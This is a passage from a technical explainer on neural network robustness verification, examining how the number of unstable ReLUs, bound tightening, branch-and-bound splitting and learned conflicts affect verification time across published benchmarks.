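|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.91 | 0 | 0% |
| Linear programs from the start | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.91 | 0 | 0% |
| Bounds computed over all valid images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 649.63 | 65 | 0.47% |
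| M in place of l and u | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 1,279.06 | 105 | 3% |

Skipping interval arithmetic and going straight to linear programs more than doubled the build time and left the number of nodes unchanged, so progressive tightening saved time without weakening the MILP. The last row shows the earlier test of M.

The third row shows the effect of loosening only the bounds. The verifier computed them as if the input could be any valid image, and required the image to lie within radius 0.1 only when it solved the MILP. The MILP still described the network exactly, but the mean solve time rose by a factor of about 700 and the mean number of nodes by a factor of 340.

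For example, suppose the small network's inputs x1 and x2 could range over [-2, 2], while the query still covered only [-1, 1]. Exact bounds over the larger box put s in [0, 4], so five ReLUs are unstable instead of three. The triangles at a1 and a2 also grow, because their bounds become [-4, 4]. The root bound falls from 1.5 to -2, even though the linear program restricts the inputs to the smaller box.

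However, the verifier can reuse bounds over the larger region for every image. The build time of 1.49 seconds excludes the 3,593 seconds spent once on these shared bounds, but spread over the 10,000 MNIST test images, that adds only about 0.36 seconds per image. The build is therefore still faster than when the verifier computes fresh bounds for each image. But reusing the bounds saves less than 2 seconds per image on the build and adds about 56 seconds to the solve.

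Tjeng and colleagues don't report how many ReLUs were unstable in these tests. The slowdown must come from some combination of extra binary variables, larger triangles and fewer eliminated labels, but the data don't show how much each contributed.

### When tightening takes longer than the search

On networks that are easy to search, computing the bounds can take most of the verification time. Xiao and colleagues also trained a larger architecture with six ReLU layers, using RS loss, and verified 1,000 images for each dataset and radius. They counted each timeout as 120 seconds in their solve times.

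| Data, radius | Unstable ReLUs | Build time (s) | Solve time (s) | Build as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 119.5 | 156.74 | 0.27 | 99.8% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 133.0 | 171.10 | 2.93 | 98% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 251.2 | 166.39 | 37.45 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 196.7 | 335.97 | 29.88 | 92% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 246.5 | 401.72 | 20.14 | 95% |

On the first network, the solver needed about a quarter of a second after more than two and a half minutes of preparation. A faster bounding method might have reduced the total time, even if it made the search larger. Xiao and colleagues didn't repeat the verification with interval bounds, so we don't know how much larger the search would have been.

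Plate and colleagues compared the two on optimisation problems over their small networks. Replacing interval bounds with linear-program bounds reduced computing time to 57%, as a geometric mean over the problems solved with both. The share of stable ReLUs rose only modestly, so smaller triangle relaxations may account for part of the speedup. But the tighter bounds didn't substantially increase the number of problems solved within the time limit. These problems aren't robustness queries, so the figures may not apply to them.

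Badilla and colleagues compared "naive", linear-program and MILP bounds, in order of increasing tightness. Their verification experiment used one network from each of four architectures and ten images per network, with a radius of 0.18 and a one-hour limit. The naive method multiplies the largest bound in one layer by the largest total weight into any unit of the next, then adds the largest constant. The result limits the absolute value of a ReLU's input, so the lower bound is always negative and the upper bound positive. Naive bounds therefore can't prove any ReLU stable, and they are looser than those from interval arithmetic.

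Badilla and colleagues solved the most queries to optimality with MILP bounds, followed by linear-program bounds and then naive bounds. When they instead counted queries solved to within 1% of the optimum, linear-program bounds did best overall. Naive bounds worked about as well as the others on the shallower networks, and MILP bounds were best on the deepest ones. They recommend linear-program bounds as a rule of thumb.

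The good results for naive bounds are surprising, since these bounds leave every ReLU unstable. One possible explanation is that the solver tightened the bounds itself and proved some ReLUs stable. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* notes that global solvers usually combine several tightening methods.

The comparison also favours MILP bounds because the one-hour limit excludes the time spent computing them, which could be up to an hour per bound. With only ten queries per network, small differences between the methods could be due to chance.

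How much tightening is worthwhile also depends on the application. In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) studied networks that control a physical system over several time steps. The network's output at one step affects its input at the next, so verifying several steps is like verifying a much deeper network. Loose bounds at the first step loosen the bounds at every later step, which makes early tightening more valuable.

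### Spending more on bounds for hard queries

Tighter bounds can help most on queries where the search has stopped making progress. Liao and colleagues tested this on six networks that were hard for α,β-CROWN. Their method, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds. If that doesn't settle the query, it recomputes the bounds layer by layer with partial MILPs, which encode a few important ReLUs with binary variables and relax the rest to triangles. With K binary variables, a partial MILP requires solving at most 2^K linear programs, however many other ReLUs are unstable.

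To choose the important ReLUs, Hybrid MILP solves one linear program for the bound being tightened. It then finds the ReLUs whose outputs in the solution differ from what a real ReLU would produce, and estimates how much each difference affects the bound. On one CIFAR-10 image, this method matched the accuracy of an earlier selection rule with about a sixth as many binary variables.

Giving binary variables to too few neurons may not improve the bounds. In the small network, suppose the verifier gives a1 a binary variable and keeps the triangle for a2. At x1 = x2 = 1, h1 is exactly 2 and a2 is 0, but the triangle still allows h2 to reach 1. So s can still reach 3, and the verifier can't prove b2 inactive without binary variables for both a1 and a2.

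Liao and colleagues also tested refined β-CROWN, which computes accurate bounds for the first layers with full MILPs and then runs branch-and-bound. The table shows the percentage of 100 images that each verifier left undecided, with the average time per image in brackets.

| Network | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
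| MNIST, 5 layers of 200 | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 100 | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 500 | 50% (1,002 s) | not run | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 20% (373 s) | not run | 11% (417 s) |

On the first network, both methods with tighter bounds left about a quarter as many images undecided as α,β-CROWN did, and took less than a tenth of the time. Refined β-CROWN is the more direct evidence that better initial bounds help, because it still relies on branch-and-bound afterwards. Hybrid MILP also uses partial MILPs for the final output, so some of its advantage comes from that step. It also isn't an exact verifier, since it never gives every unstable ReLU a binary variable. Liao and colleagues don't report how many ReLUs the better bounds made stable.

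Full MILPs become too slow as networks grow. Liao and colleagues say that refined β-CROWN can handle at most about 2,000 ReLUs, and on the eight-layer networks it could compute full-MILP bounds for only some of the units. They also compared partial MILPs with full MILPs stopped early on one image from the convolutional network. The partial MILPs gave tighter bounds in less than a tenth of the time because they had far fewer binary variables.

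Liao and colleagues use fewer binary variables in deeper layers because the MILPs get larger and they aim to spend about the same time on each layer. On the MNIST networks, they use at least 48 for each bound in the second layer, 21 in the third and 6 in the fifth. Badilla and colleagues suggest almost the opposite, with naive bounds in the first layers, linear programs in the middle and MILPs in the deepest layers, where linear-program bounds are loosest, but they didn't test this combination. Liao and colleagues' third-layer experiment supports computing accurate bounds early. In the first layer, interval arithmetic is exact and takes hardly more computation than the naive method.

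Easy queries don't require this extra work. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet that α,β-CROWN verified quickly, Hybrid MILP took the same time because it didn't have to compute any partial MILPs.

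## How does the number of unstable ReLUs fall during the search?

The unstable count describes a query before any split. Each split adds a constraint, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, which rules out some of the inputs. Other ReLUs may have only one possible phase over the remaining inputs, so the verifier doesn't need to split them. A branch can therefore need far fewer splits than there are unstable ReLUs at the root, but only if the verifier detects which ReLUs have become stable, which takes extra computation at every node.

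### What one split can settle

With interval bounds, the small network has five unstable ReLUs: a1, a2, b1, b2 and b3. Suppose the verifier splits b3 = s - 1. If b3 is inactive, s is at most 1, so b1 = s - 3.5 is at most -2.5 and b2 = s - 2.5 is at most -1.5. Both are therefore inactive as well, which leaves only a1 and a2 unstable.

If b3 is active, s is at least 1. This raises the lower bounds of b1 and b2 to -2.5 and -1.5, but their upper bounds stay at 0.5 and 1.5, so both remain unstable. Four unstable ReLUs are left on this side and two on the other.

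In the earlier search, which kept the interval bounds at every node, the inactive side had a lower bound of 1.5 on y. With b1 and b2 settled, y is exactly x1 + 3 and the bound rises to 2. The tighter bound doesn't reduce the number of nodes here, because 1.5 was already enough to prove y exceeds 1.4, but it could on a harder property.

The number of truly unstable ReLUs cannot rise along a branch, because each node's inputs are a subset of its parent's. The verifier's count falls by at least one with each split, and how much further it falls depends on how the verifier updates its bounds.

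### Recomputing bounds or keeping the root's

The most thorough approach is to recompute every pre-activation bound at every node. Marabou, which runs on CPUs, propagates bounds at each node, and Elsaleh and colleagues note that this can show that a node is impossible or that a ReLU's phase is forced.

GPU verifiers usually don't recompute the hidden layers' bounds during the search. Zhou and colleagues explain that existing implementations compute them once, at the root, and then optimise only the bound on the final output. β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method in α,β-CROWN, could in theory optimise the hidden bounds too, but hidden units typically outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, so the extra work would outweigh the benefit. After d splits on a branch, such a verifier still treats U - d ReLUs as unstable, and each keeps the triangle it had at the root.

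The verifier can update the bounds faster by storing the linear limits that bound propagation gives for each ReLU's input at the root, then re-evaluating them whenever a split shrinks the range of the network's inputs. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable, Zhou and colleagues say that full propagation can take 10 seconds per node and re-evaluation 0.3 seconds. At those speeds, processing 1,000 nodes one at a time would take almost three hours with full propagation and five minutes with re-evaluation.

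Re-evaluation can leave some ReLUs unstable that full propagation would prove stable. Suppose the verifier splits b2 in the small network and takes the active side, where s ≥ 2.5. The stored upper limit is s ≤ x1 + 2, so x1 must be at least 0.5. Re-evaluating that limit for x1 in [0.5, 1] gives s ≤ 3, the same bound as before.

Full propagation also updates the triangles in the first layer. With x1 in [0.5, 1], a1 and a2 both lie in [-0.5, 2], and their upper edges become

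h1 ≤ 0.8·a1 + 0.4, h2 ≤ 0.8·a2 + 0.4

Adding these gives s ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. But this side of the split requires s ≥ 2.5, so it contains no inputs and b2 is always inactive. Even linear programs couldn't prove this at the root.

### Clipping the input region

Clip-and-Verify, the method of Zhou and colleagues, starts by turning each split into a constraint on the network's inputs. In the first hidden layer, the split is already such a constraint because z is a linear function of the inputs. In deeper layers, the method uses the stored linear limits on z. The upper limit must be at least 0 if the split requires z ≥ 0, and the lower limit must be at most 0 if it requires z ≤ 0. These constraints may keep some inputs that don't belong to the node, but they never remove one that does.

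The method then uses the constraints in two ways. Relaxed clipping finds the smallest box around the inputs that satisfy a constraint and re-evaluates the stored limits over it. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two ReLUs, where x1 lies in [-1, 2], x2 lies in [-2, 1], and the ReLU inputs are

z1 = x1 - 7·x2 + 6, z2 = 5·x1 - x2 - 7

At the root, z1 lies in [-2, 22] and z2 in [-13, 5], so both ReLUs are unstable. On the branch where z1 ≤ 0, the inputs satisfy x1 ≤ 7·x2 - 6. Since x2 is at most 1, x1 is at most 1, and since x1 is at least -1, x2 is at least 5/7. Over this smaller box, z2 is at most 5 - 5/7 - 7, or about -2.71. The second ReLU is therefore inactive, so a single split fixes the state of both ReLUs on this branch.

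The output in this example is the first ReLU's output minus the second's, and the property is that it never falls below 0. Where z1 ≤ 0, both ReLUs output 0, so the property holds. Where z1 > 0, the property fails, since x1 = 2 and x2 = 1 give z1 = 1, z2 = 2 and an output of -1. Because both ReLUs are settled on the first side, the verifier can move on to the second, which contains this counterexample.

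Complete clipping tightens the bounds of individual ReLUs directly. To find the largest z2 when z1 ≤ 0, choose any β ≥ 0. Because -β·z1 can't be negative, z2 is at most z2 - β·z1, which equals

(5 - β)·x1 + (7β - 1)·x2 - 7 - 6β

The maximum of this expression over the original box is easy to calculate and gives a valid upper bound for every β. The best β is either 0 or a value at which the coefficient of x1 or x2 changes sign, so we only need to check three values. The bound is 5 at β = 0, about 1.86 at β = 1/7 and -3 at β = 5. The bound of -3 is the true maximum and is slightly tighter than the -2.71 from relaxed clipping.

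With one constraint and n inputs, sorting these values of β takes time proportional to n log n and gives the exact optimum of the linear limit. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time, which gives valid bounds but may not reach the best ones. On a hard aircraft collision-avoidance query, the method took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU. The commercial solver Gurobi, stopped after ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and was similarly accurate.

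### How much clipping saves

Zhou and colleagues added clipping to β-CROWN and ran both versions on the same hardware, using benchmarks from the verification competition. Each arrow below goes from the result without clipping to the result with it.

| Benchmark | Queries proved | Mean nodes | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 → 63 | 2,106 → 478 | 9.17 → 6.06 |
| oval22 | 20 → 22 | 30,950 → 20,191 | 29.39 → 28.15 |
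| CIFAR-100 | 119 → 126 | 1,536 → 153 | 8.15 → 6.59 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 → 140 | 831 → 188 | 8.65 → 9.48 |

The means cover only the queries that each version proved, so the average for the version with clipping probably includes some harder queries. Even so, clipping reduces the number of nodes much more than the time. On CIFAR-100, the search with clipping needed 90% fewer nodes but only 19% less time, because each node took longer to process.

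The comparison is cleaner on three other CIFAR-10 networks, because β-CROWN verified the same share of images with and without clipping. Clipping reduced the number of nodes by 92%, 86% and 69%, and the time by 74%, 50% and 20%. On the first network, the number of nodes per image fell from 12,621 to 1,037.

Zhou and colleagues also combined clipping with BICCOS, a method that turns refuted combinations of phases into extra constraints. This raised the number of queries proved from 121 to 131 on CIFAR-100 and from 138 to 144 on TinyImageNet.

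The paper's headline 96% reduction in nodes comes from a benchmark on which the verifier splits the input region instead of the ReLUs. There the clipping constraints come from the output, and the verifier discards any part of the region where the lower bound on the output already proves the property. Total time on that benchmark fell by only 27%. On another input-splitting benchmark, complete clipping halved the nodes but raised the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds.

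Complete clipping can be applied to only some of the unstable ReLUs. On one CIFAR-10 network, Zhou and colleagues varied how many were tightened in each layer, choosing those whose relaxation seemed to affect the output most.

| ReLUs tightened per layer | Images proved | Mean nodes | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (β-CROWN) | 84 | 6,109 | 4.20 |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.24 |
| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.83 |
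| all | 85 | 1,882 | 8.23 |

Tightening every ReLU cut the number of nodes by more than two thirds but nearly doubled the time. Zhou and colleagues write that selecting which ReLUs to tighten saves up to 19% of the time on this network, but these figures show two more proofs and no time saved.

None of these results includes the number of ReLUs that clipping made stable. Clipping also shrinks the triangles of ReLUs that stay unstable and identifies nodes that contain no inputs, and either could reduce the search. The results are good evidence that tighter bounds inside the nodes help, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from making ReLUs stable.

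### When one phase forces another

A verifier can work out some dependencies between phases before it makes any split. In the small network, b1, b2 and b3 are each s minus a constant, with b1 always the smallest and b3 the largest. So if one of them is inactive, any smaller one is too, and if one is active, any larger one is too.

A MILP can include these dependencies as inequalities between binary variables. If A1, A2 and A3 equal 1 when b1, b2 and b3 are active, the constraint is

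A1 ≤ A2 ≤ A3

Only four of the eight combinations satisfy it. With a1 and a2 included, the number of possible patterns falls from 32 to 16, although five ReLUs are still unstable at the root. Dependencies can therefore reduce the search without making any ReLU stable at the root.

More generally, if one ReLU's input is never larger than another's, the first is inactive whenever the second is. A verifier can check this by bounding the difference between the two inputs. This check misses some dependencies. In the example of Zhou and colleagues, an inactive first ReLU forces the second to be inactive, even though z2 is larger than z1 for some network inputs. Checking every pair also becomes slow, since 1,000 unstable ReLUs form about 500,000 pairs.

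Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues built a verification method on such dependencies in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (2020). In the competition results that Zhou and colleagues collected, Venus2, a verifier that builds on this work, proved 17 of the oval22 queries in an average of 387 seconds. β-CROWN proved 20 in an average of 29 seconds on newer hardware. The two verifiers differ in many other ways, so we can't judge from these results how useful dependency analysis is by itself.

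NeuralSAT, by Duong and colleagues, combines the kind of search used in SMT solvers with bound propagation. Its neuron stabilisation step, from 2024, tries to reduce the number of unstable ReLUs during the search by tightening their bounds until their phases are fixed. *Clip-and-Verify* reports that NeuralSAT proved 138 queries on the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark in 1,317 seconds, and that α,β-CROWN proved the same number in 281 seconds. But α,β-CROWN split the input region there, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stabilisation. A direct test would run NeuralSAT with and without the stabilisation step and count the ReLUs it fixed.

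### Testing both phases before the search

In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) find dependencies between ReLUs before the search starts. The verifier temporarily makes each unstable ReLU active and tightens the bounds with one quick pass, then does the same with the ReLU inactive. For 1,000 unstable ReLUs, this takes 2,000 passes instead of 500,000 pairwise checks.

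If assuming one phase leads to a contradiction, the ReLU must have the other phase for every input in the region, and it is stable for the rest of the search. Otherwise the verifier records any other ReLUs whose phases the assumption fixed. In the small network, one pass proves b1 inactive, and a second proves b2 inactive if it recomputes the first layer's triangles. The verifier is then left with three unstable ReLUs, which is the true number, and it has not had to solve a MILP.

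The two passes can also tighten the bounds of other units. Suppose a unit's input is at most 2 when a given ReLU is active and at most 3 when it is inactive. Every point in the input region falls into one of these two cases, so 3 is a valid upper bound over the whole region. This may be lower than the verifier's bound at the root.

At each node of the search, a SAT solver combines the recorded facts with the phases fixed so far. Without computing any numerical bounds, it can force further phases or show that the node is impossible. The verifier also uses the facts to shorten conflicts, which are combinations of phases it has already refuted. A conflict with fewer phases rules out more nodes. When the search finds new phases that hold over the whole region, the verifier retests the ReLUs that are still unstable.

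Davis and Wu added these steps to the latest versions of Marabou and α,β-CROWN, which already learned conflicts. The table gives results for queries that the verifiers proved.

| Verifier and benchmark | Queries proved | Mean nodes | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, aircraft collision avoidance | 99 → 124 | 1,724 → 795 | 142.2 → 75.6 |
| Marabou, MNIST | 102 → 137 | 16.0 → 13.3 | 12.8 → 37.7 |
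| Marabou, SafeNLP (text) | 242 → 266 | 3,983 → 2,309 | 42.5 → 25.9 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 network 1 | 91 → 92 | 2,447 → 1,583 | 5.1 → 4.3 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 network 2 | 88 → 90 | 4,434 → 2,713 | 13.3 → 10.1 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 network 3 | 95 → 97 | 9,096 → 2,652 | 17.9 → 16.1 |
| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 → 135 | 1,684 → 1,763 | 31.0 → 30.0 |

Marabou gained far more than α,β-CROWN. Its largest relative gain was on MNIST, where it completed 34% more proofs, although the mean time tripled. Testing the phases took 19% of the total time on that benchmark, and the 35 additional proofs were probably slow. On SafeNLP, the new version found 575 counterexamples instead of 596. Davis and Wu attribute the drop to chance, because the new facts change the order in which Marabou explores the nodes.

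Davis and Wu come closer than Zhou and colleagues to measuring what happens to the ReLUs, because they report how many bounds tightened when the verifier combined the two passes. Testing one ReLU can tighten the bounds of several others. Marabou tightened an average of 733 bounds per query after testing 182 ReLUs on the collision-avoidance networks, 1,022 after testing 353 on MNIST, and only three after testing 105 on SafeNLP.

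A bound can tighten without crossing zero, so these figures still aren't counts of ReLUs that became stable. Stability also probably wasn't the only cause of the improvement. On SafeNLP, Marabou proved 24 more queries even though this step tightened almost no bounds, so the gain may have come mostly from shorter conflicts. On the 61 SafeNLP queries where Marabou tried to shorten conflicts, it succeeded about 96% of the time.

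### Reusing conflicts from earlier queries

A verifier can use a conflict to fix a ReLU's phase as well as to rule out a node. If it has shown that three phases can't occur together and two of them hold at the current node, the third ReLU must take the opposite phase. Elsaleh and colleagues apply this to conflicts from earlier queries on the same network. At each node of a new query, a SAT solver checks the phases fixed so far against the stored conflicts and passes any forced phases back to Marabou as constraints.

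They tested this on three tasks. The first was to find the largest radius at which an MNIST classifier is robust, which takes a series of queries at different radii. Reusing conflicts from larger radii cut the mean time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and Marabou finished 185 of the 1,000 images instead of 160.

The second task was to prove the stability of a spacecraft controller. When a query timed out, the verifier halved the query's input region and reused the conflicts it had already found when searching each half. The mean time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds over 491 queries. Elsaleh and colleagues excluded another 189 queries that finished without halving, so the speedup over all 680 would be smaller.

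In the third task, the verifier looked for a small set of pixels sufficient to determine a network's classification of a traffic sign. Reusing conflicts reduced the average set size only slightly, from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, on the 70 images where reuse was possible.

For each task, Elsaleh and colleagues report a single combined count of how often the stored conflicts ruled out a node or forced a phase, so we can't tell how many ReLUs the conflicts settled. The count averaged 8.2 per task for the robustness radius, 1.7 for the spacecraft controller and 2.3 for the traffic signs. With so few events, stability could be the main cause of the speedups only if each forced phase made many other ReLUs stable. Ruling out a single node near the root can remove a large part of the search without making any ReLU stable, which would explain how the time could halve with fewer than two events per query.

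## How well does the count predict the time of a single query?

Someone running a verifier usually has one network and wants to know which of its queries will take longest. This can't be inferred from the comparisons between networks, because networks with more unstable ReLUs can take longer on average even if queries with more unstable ReLUs don't take longer within any one network.

### Why averages can mislead

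Here is an invented example with two networks and three queries on each.

| Network | Unstable ReLUs in each query | Time for each query (s) | Mean count | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 100, 110 | 3, 2, 1 | 100 | 2 |
| B | 490, 500, 510 | 30, 20, 10 | 500 | 20 |

On average, network B has more unstable ReLUs and takes longer. But on each network, the query with the most unstable ReLUs is the fastest. Pooling the six queries hides this, because the rank correlation between count and time is still positive, at 0.54.

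This happens because the ordinary correlation coefficient is calculated from the covariance. When the networks have equal numbers of queries, the covariance over all queries is the covariance of the network averages plus the average covariance within the networks. In the example, these are 1,800 and about -37, so the difference between the networks outweighs the opposite trend inside them. There can also be a strong relationship on every network and none between their averages.

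### A few queries do most of the branching

The 2017 data show how much queries on one network can differ. Tjeng and colleagues give percentiles for the number of search-tree nodes in each of their eleven settings, six of which are shown below. A 95th percentile of 3 means that 95% of images needed at most three nodes.

| Network and training | Data, radius | Mean unstable ReLUs | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Most nodes |
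|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, adversarial | MNIST, 0.1 | 55 | 1 | 3 | 2,129 | 103,481 |
| Small convolutional, LP | MNIST, 0.1 | 121 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,387 |
| One hidden layer, SDP | MNIST, 0.1 | 298 | 17,608 | 21,689 | 27,120 | 29,887 |
| Large convolutional, LP | MNIST, 0.1 | 312 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20,784 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | MNIST, 0.1 | 546 | 201 | 3,529 | 20,195 | 50,360 |
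| ResNet, LP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1,906 | 1 | 3 | 1,339 | 5,022 |

The small convolutional network with LP training was the fastest of the eleven to verify. It averaged 121 unstable ReLUs per image, but over 95% of the images needed no branching, while the hardest needed 1,387 nodes. The mean was 1.91 nodes over 10,000 test images, or about 19,100 in total, and the hardest 100 images must account for at least 98% of those nodes.

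Tjeng and colleagues don't report unstable counts for individual images, so we can't calculate the correlation between count and solving time within this network. But many of the easy images must have had many unstable ReLUs. Even if the hardest 500 images had averaged 1,000, the other 9,500 would have averaged about 75.

The network with two hidden layers has the fewest unstable ReLUs, yet its hardest query needed more nodes than the hardest query in nine of the other ten settings. (The time limit cut off some searches on other networks, so their true maximums may be higher.) That query needed almost 1,200 times the network's mean number of nodes. The network has only 400 ReLUs, so no query can have much more than seven times the mean unstable count of 55. The count could therefore explain the spread only if each extra unstable ReLU multiplied the size of the search. The 2^U limit allows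 this, but such growth is hard to reconcile with most queries on the same network needing no branching.

On the large convolutional network, a single image accounted for about a quarter of all the nodes. But on the network with one hidden layer, a tenth of the queries needed more than 17,000 nodes each, so the high average doesn't come from a handful of images.

When queries are easy, the count may predict total time better than it predicts the number of search nodes. On the small convolutional network with LP training, the verifier spends most of its time computing bounds, and queries with more unstable ReLUs should need more linear programs at that stage even when they need no search.

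### Slow solves with few binary variables

Xiao and colleagues, who used the same verifier, looked at solve time separately. They report that it correlated strongly with the number of binary variables and with the total number of variables, except in the slow solves with few binary variables mentioned earlier. They give no correlation coefficient for single queries, so we don't know how common these exceptions were.

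Some of their queries timed out even on networks with low average counts. The table covers the three MNIST networks they trained with RS loss in their main comparison, each verified on 10,000 images with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

| Radius | Mean unstable ReLUs | Mean solve time (s) | Images that timed out | Share of total solve time spent on timeouts |
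|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101.0 | 0.49 | 5 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 108.4 | 1.13 | 19 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 101.5 | 2.78 | 102 | 44% |

At radius 0.1, five images took at least 240 times as long as the average. At radius 0.3, about 1% of the images used 44% of the solve time. These images may have had unusually many unstable ReLUs, but the remark about slow solves with few binary variables suggests this wasn't always the reason.

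### Predicting timeouts during the search

In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) tested whether a program can recognise hard queries early enough to stop them. They used the verifiers α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval on eleven benchmarks, each with one network and between 500 and 980 queries. They trained a separate predictor for each of the 27 compatible pairs of verifier and benchmark, so each predictor had to distinguish between queries on the same network.

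Their predictors use two kinds of information, or features. The static features are available before branch-and-bound starts:

- the number of unstable ReLUs
- the bounds on the output from an incomplete method, which α,β-CROWN and Oval then try to improve
- the prediction margin, which is the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest on the original image
- the attack margin, which is the same gap on the image an attack produced when trying to cause a mistake
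- for VeriNet, the share of output constraints that the first linear programs already settled.

The dynamic features describe the search so far. They include the number of subproblems created, the number already bounded, the share proved, the depth of the tree and the current bounds on the output. For the verifiers that process subproblems in batches on a GPU, they also include the number of batches completed and the time taken by the latest batch.

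Every 10 seconds, a random forest, which combines the predictions of 200 decision trees, estimates the probability that the query will reach the 600-second limit. If the probability is above 99%, the method stops the run and records the answer as unknown. Otherwise the verifier continues for another 10 seconds, and a different forest, trained for that point in the search, makes a new prediction.

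To test this, Kaulen and colleagues first ran every query up to the full time limit and recorded its features. They then trained the forests on four fifths of the queries and simulated early stopping on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every query. The forests caught 84% of timeouts on average (85% in König's account of the study) and wrongly stopped 5% of the queries that the verifier would have solved after the first 10 seconds. Running time fell by an average of 64%.

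Across all 27 combinations, early stopping lost only 41 of the 13,348 answers that the verifiers found without it. The time saved doesn't account for the full-length runs needed for training, so the method is worthwhile mainly when someone has many more queries to verify on the same network.

The threshold of 99% matters because solvable queries can look like timeouts early in the search. With a threshold of 50%, VeriNet would have used 4% of its original time on the CIFAR-100 benchmark but lost 46 of its 279 answers. At 99%, it used 49% of the time and lost none.

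Some of the timeouts were also easy to predict. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark named after the verifier Marabou, each verifier solved 11 to 15 queries after the first 10 seconds and timed out on more than 300. Predicting a timeout for every query still running at 10 seconds would have been right at least 95% of the time. The forests were right 99% of the time for α,β-CROWN and 96% for Oval, but only 93% for VeriNet, where they stopped about half of the remaining queries that it would have solved.

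### Where the unstable count ranks

Kaulen and colleagues used two methods to measure how much each feature mattered. They calculated Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features according to how much each one changes it when combined with the others. They also repeated the experiments, leaving out one feature at a time.

For α,β-CROWN, the most important features were the number of subproblems created, the number already bounded and the current lower bound on the output. The unstable count was described as having "minor importance". For VeriNet, the number of subproblems bounded and the share proved mattered most, and the unstable count again had little importance. For Oval, the size and depth of the tree and the number and timing of GPU batches mattered most, but the importance of the unstable count was not discussed.

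They suggest that the unstable count mattered so little because it sets only the maximum depth of the tree, and 600 seconds wasn't long enough to explore the whole tree.

The static features were more useful at the early checks, when the tree provided less information. But among them, Kaulen and colleagues single out the initial bounds and the attack results. These were the most important of all the features for α,β-CROWN on two fully connected MNIST networks, where it used a MILP solver for up to the first 240 seconds. On these networks, leaving out the attack margin increased running times and reduced the number of solved queries.

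The unstable count could still be related to verification time despite its low importance in these forests. If queries with more unstable ReLUs produce larger trees, a forest that has the size of the tree after 10 seconds already has much of the information in the count, so removing only the count would make little difference. A fair test would measure how well the count predicts the time by itself, and then how much it adds to the other features available before the search. Kaulen and colleagues don't report either result.

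### Predicting the time itself

Recognising a timeout is easier than predicting how long a query will take. Kaulen and colleagues also trained random forests to estimate the running time from the features available 10 seconds into a run. The table summarises the rank correlations between predicted and actual times, each calculated on a single benchmark and excluding queries that finished within that time.

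| Verifier | Benchmarks | Lowest correlation | Median | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 11 | -0.37 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| VeriNet | 10 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Oval | 6 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

The two highest correlations for α,β-CROWN, 0.95 and 0.93, come from the fully connected MNIST networks where it used the MILP solver. The lowest comes from a benchmark on which it solved only one query after the first 10 seconds, so there was almost nothing to rank. The correlations also include timeouts, so a model can score well by separating solved queries from unsolved ones, even if it doesn't rank the solved ones accurately.

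In five of the 27 combinations, predicting the mean time for every query would have been more accurate than using the model's predictions. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the predictions didn't generalise well enough to be useful. König goes further, saying it seems impossible to extrapolate precise running times to new queries. These models learned from the unstable count, all the other features and 10 seconds of search, so the count alone is unlikely to give accurate times on these networks.

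Kareem (2023), in *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification*, tried to predict query times from the MILP itself. She ran the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on 10,000 MNIST images at radius 0.1, with a time limit of 9,600 seconds. The network, which was the slowest in the 2017 data, has a single hidden layer of 500 ReLUs. It is well suited to studying the unstable count because all its unstable ReLUs can actually switch. With the default solver settings, 2,658 of the queries timed out.

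Kareem extracted hundreds of features from each MILP, including its size, its bounds and statistics from solving it as far as the root node. She trained random forests on two sets of these features to predict running time, with root mean squared errors of 0.686 and 0.92. If these errors are in powers of ten, as is usual for running-time prediction, they correspond to factors of about 5 and 8. Earlier work on other kinds of MILP had achieved errors below 0.5.

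The MIP gap, the distance between the best solution found and the best bound proved so far, was among the ten most important features in five of eight models. Bounds from the linear relaxation were also often in the top ten. Kareem concludes that no single feature was enough to predict the running time, but she doesn't test the number of unstable ReLUs separately.

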